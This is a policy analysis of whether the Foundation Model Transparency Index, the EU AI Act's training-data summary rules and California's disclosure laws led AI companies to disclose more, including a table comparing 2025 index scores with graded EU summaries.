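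The index's team compares the eight companies that were also in the 2023 edition with the six that were new in 2024. The returning companies averaged 58.3 and the newcomers 57.5. If being ranked had made companies more open, the returning companies should have been well ahead, so the small gap suggests that asking companies for a report mattered more than having ranked them before. But the newcomers also knew that the team would publish their scores, and nobody knows what they would have scored in 2023.

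Selection is another problem, because companies that expect to do well, or already value transparency, are more likely to write a report. The companies with the lowest scores in 2023 also had the most points left to gain. Five of the eight returning companies had a different flagship model in 2024, so some of their gains may reflect better documentation they would have written anyway.

Some companies also told the index team that they took part because their customers wanted to understand how transparent the products were. For these companies, the index may have been a convenient way to answer an existing demand.

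In 2025, companies could also raise their scores by wording their answers better. Wan and colleagues found that, with sample answers to follow, companies wrote disclosures that were longer, more standardised and closer to what earned a point. This can help readers, as when IBM gave its risk test results in the report itself instead of referring to a technical report. But a company can gain a point this way without making any new information public.

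The index caused some disclosures, because companies published facts in reports they wrote at its researchers' request. The evidence that they did so because they cared about their rank is much weaker.

### How organisations respond to other rankings

Research on other rankings shows that they can influence companies and that organisations game them. Bommasani and colleagues draw on Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index that rated 26 large technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen reviewed the project's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies and given campaigners a useful resource.

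Bommasani and colleagues expect their index to work in a similar way. Journalists, investors and customers can use the scores to press a company for more information, and employees who already want more transparency can point to a specific indicator the company fails to meet. The effect could take years to appear and would be hard to detect from the scores alone.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that after *U.S. News* began ranking American law schools, many schools put money and effort into whatever the ranking measured. Some manipulated the figures, for example by moving students with low test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking didn't count.

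Companies could game the index in similar ways, because they choose their own flagship models and have sample answers to copy. IBM relied on the samples, but that isn't evidence of gaming, since its answers also contain many facts that no other company disclosed.

Audits of face recognition provide the kind of comparison that the index lacks. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A follow-up audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had considerably reduced these gaps. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those originally found in the other three. The difference is fairly good evidence that publicly naming the companies led them to improve.

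The audits measured how well the systems worked, so those companies could improve their results only by changing their products, but a company can raise its score on the index without changing its model.

### Reports, model cards and training itself

Most of the known responses to the index are answers in its transparency reports, but some companies changed the documents they publish for their own users. During the 2024 process, AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI made significant changes to theirs. These changes are more valuable because someone who has never heard of the index will still find the information.

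The index also changed how some companies work internally. Wan and colleagues report that companies developed processes for preparing their 2024 reports. Lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to approve a disclosure, especially at large companies. Some companies didn't have the information and would have had to pay to produce it. If a company starts measuring its energy use in order to report it, that changes its record-keeping but not how it trains its model.

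No company is publicly known to have changed its training data, reward signal or safety training because of the index. This is unsurprising, since companies earn points only for disclosure.

The index is also unlikely to have prompted the most useful recent disclosures about alignment, because they would have earned no points. In these disclosures, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and Anthropic said that it gave Claude Opus 4.5 no reward for the content of its reasoning.

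### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose AI model (roughly what the index calls a foundation model) to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. For each type of data, such as text or images, the company reports the size as one of three bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

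The company also states which of six kinds of source it used: public datasets, licensed data, private data from third parties, its own web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that the company doesn't have to disclose how much data came from each. A company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that relied mainly on licensed text.

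Some parts of the template are more specific, requiring companies to name their crawlers and list the main web domains they crawled. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Companies must also explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. They can disclose less about licensed data.

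The summary must cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, but it concerns only the data. A company can report that it used synthetic data without revealing other things that shaped the model's conduct, such as what the company rewarded or whether a grader saw the model's reasoning.

The company must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model to the public. It must do so by the day the model goes on sale in the EU, according to Slaughter and May. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

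The Act also requires more extensive private documentation, which the law firm Steptoe lists separately from the public summary. Companies must record how they trained the model, the main design choices they made and what they designed the model to optimise for. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary guidelines for complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. The EU's AI Office can request the full information, and businesses that build on the model receive a shorter version. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of this information but can't require them to.

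Officials may therefore learn about a training objective that the public never sees. Disclosing it to officials could improve oversight, but it would not earn the company a point on the index.

### California's disclosure laws

California has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets since January 2026, under a law known as AB 2013. A summary might help an artist learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

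The first disclosures were vague. In January, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's as broad and general. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) says Google published a single brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Google did acknowledge that it might train on copyrighted material and consumer information. The paper concludes that none of the companies disclosed enough for anyone to act on.

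xAI has challenged the law in court. A federal judge declined to block it temporarily, and xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision in November 2026. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

A second California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. It focuses on catastrophic risks and incidents, and a company can comply without describing its reward signal.

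### What companies had published by December 2026

For several months, the EU rule had little visible effect. In late 2025, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the campaign group Open Future, found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short passages about the training data for their newest models, well below what the template requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading developers still had not published any summaries in March 2026.

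That changed as enforcement approached. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, describes the 39 training summaries its researchers had found by 7 August. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training summary, how they were complying with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

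By 2 December, the count in the tracker that accompanies AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries. The lab also listed 46 models that it believes should have a summary but could not find one for. It grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

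The table compares these results with the 2025 index. Where a company's models have different grades, it gives the range.

| Company | Index score, 2025 | Wrote its own index report | EU summary found | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | No | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | No | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Not listed | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | Yes | C to C+ | D+ |
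| Google | 41 | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | Yes | C | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | Not listed | – | – |
| Mistral | 18 | No | Yes | C | C |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | Yes | D | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | No | Yes | C to C+ | C |

Five of the six companies that did not write a report for the 2025 index have published at least one EU summary. These five include Mistral and Midjourney, which earned no upstream points in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe and Cohere, which all declined to take part in the 2025 index, have now also published summaries under the law. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, including one for Phi-2, its flagship in the 2024 index.

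IBM and Writer topped the 2025 index and fully signed the Code of Practice, but AIAL found no summary from either. They may have published summaries somewhere obscure, since the lab's researchers found some of the other companies' summaries only by accident. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. It includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which may not need a summary until August 2027 because it was the company's flagship by May 2025.

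The timing suggests that the law caused many of these disclosures. OpenAI says on a help page that it publishes its summaries in line with its obligations under the Act. Anthropic has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and several later models, but AIAL found none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. This is consistent with Anthropic starting to comply as enforcement approached. Anthropic published a long and informative system card for Opus 4.5, but apparently no EU summary.

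New releases also explain some of the increase, because each new model needs a summary as soon as it goes on sale. The law was not much more effective than the index until fines became possible. In 2024 the index team got 14 reports within a few months by asking for them, while the leading developers published no summaries in the first seven months of the EU rule.

The two influences are also hard to separate completely. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the 2023 index for the AI Act's transparency requirements, and Bommasani was one of the 13 experts who wrote the Code of Practice. The index may therefore have influenced some companies indirectly, by helping to shape the rules they now follow.

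### Whether the summaries will raise scores

Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the template for the EU summaries and predicted that the summaries would raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. That edition had not appeared by early December 2026, but the published summaries give some idea of what to expect.

Companies now disclose more about their data than they did a year ago. xAI earned no points for data acquisition or data properties in 2025. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI now reports in its summary for Grok 4.5 that it used all six kinds of source, and it puts the model in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. OpenAI disclosed that it trains on data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex.

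But many of these answers would probably not earn a point. The index requires a figure, while the largest band for text covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. Maynard found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, all fall into that band. In August, AIAL found that most companies named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without specifying which version they used. None listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires this. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, and the index's scorers have refused points for less ambiguous answers.

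A well-completed summary could plausibly earn points on four of the 2025 indicators: how a company acquires data, its main public datasets, its crawler, and the products whose user data it trains on. Nine of the 13 companies have published summaries. If all nine gained all four points, the average score would rise by about 2.8 points (36/13). The real gain from these four indicators would be smaller, because some companies already earn some of the points. Good answers about synthetic data could add a little more.

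The forecast is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but a gain of this size could easily go unnoticed, because changes to the list of companies alone lowered the average by about 11 points in 2025. The summaries cover only what went into the training data, so they won't help companies earn the points for training stages and objectives.
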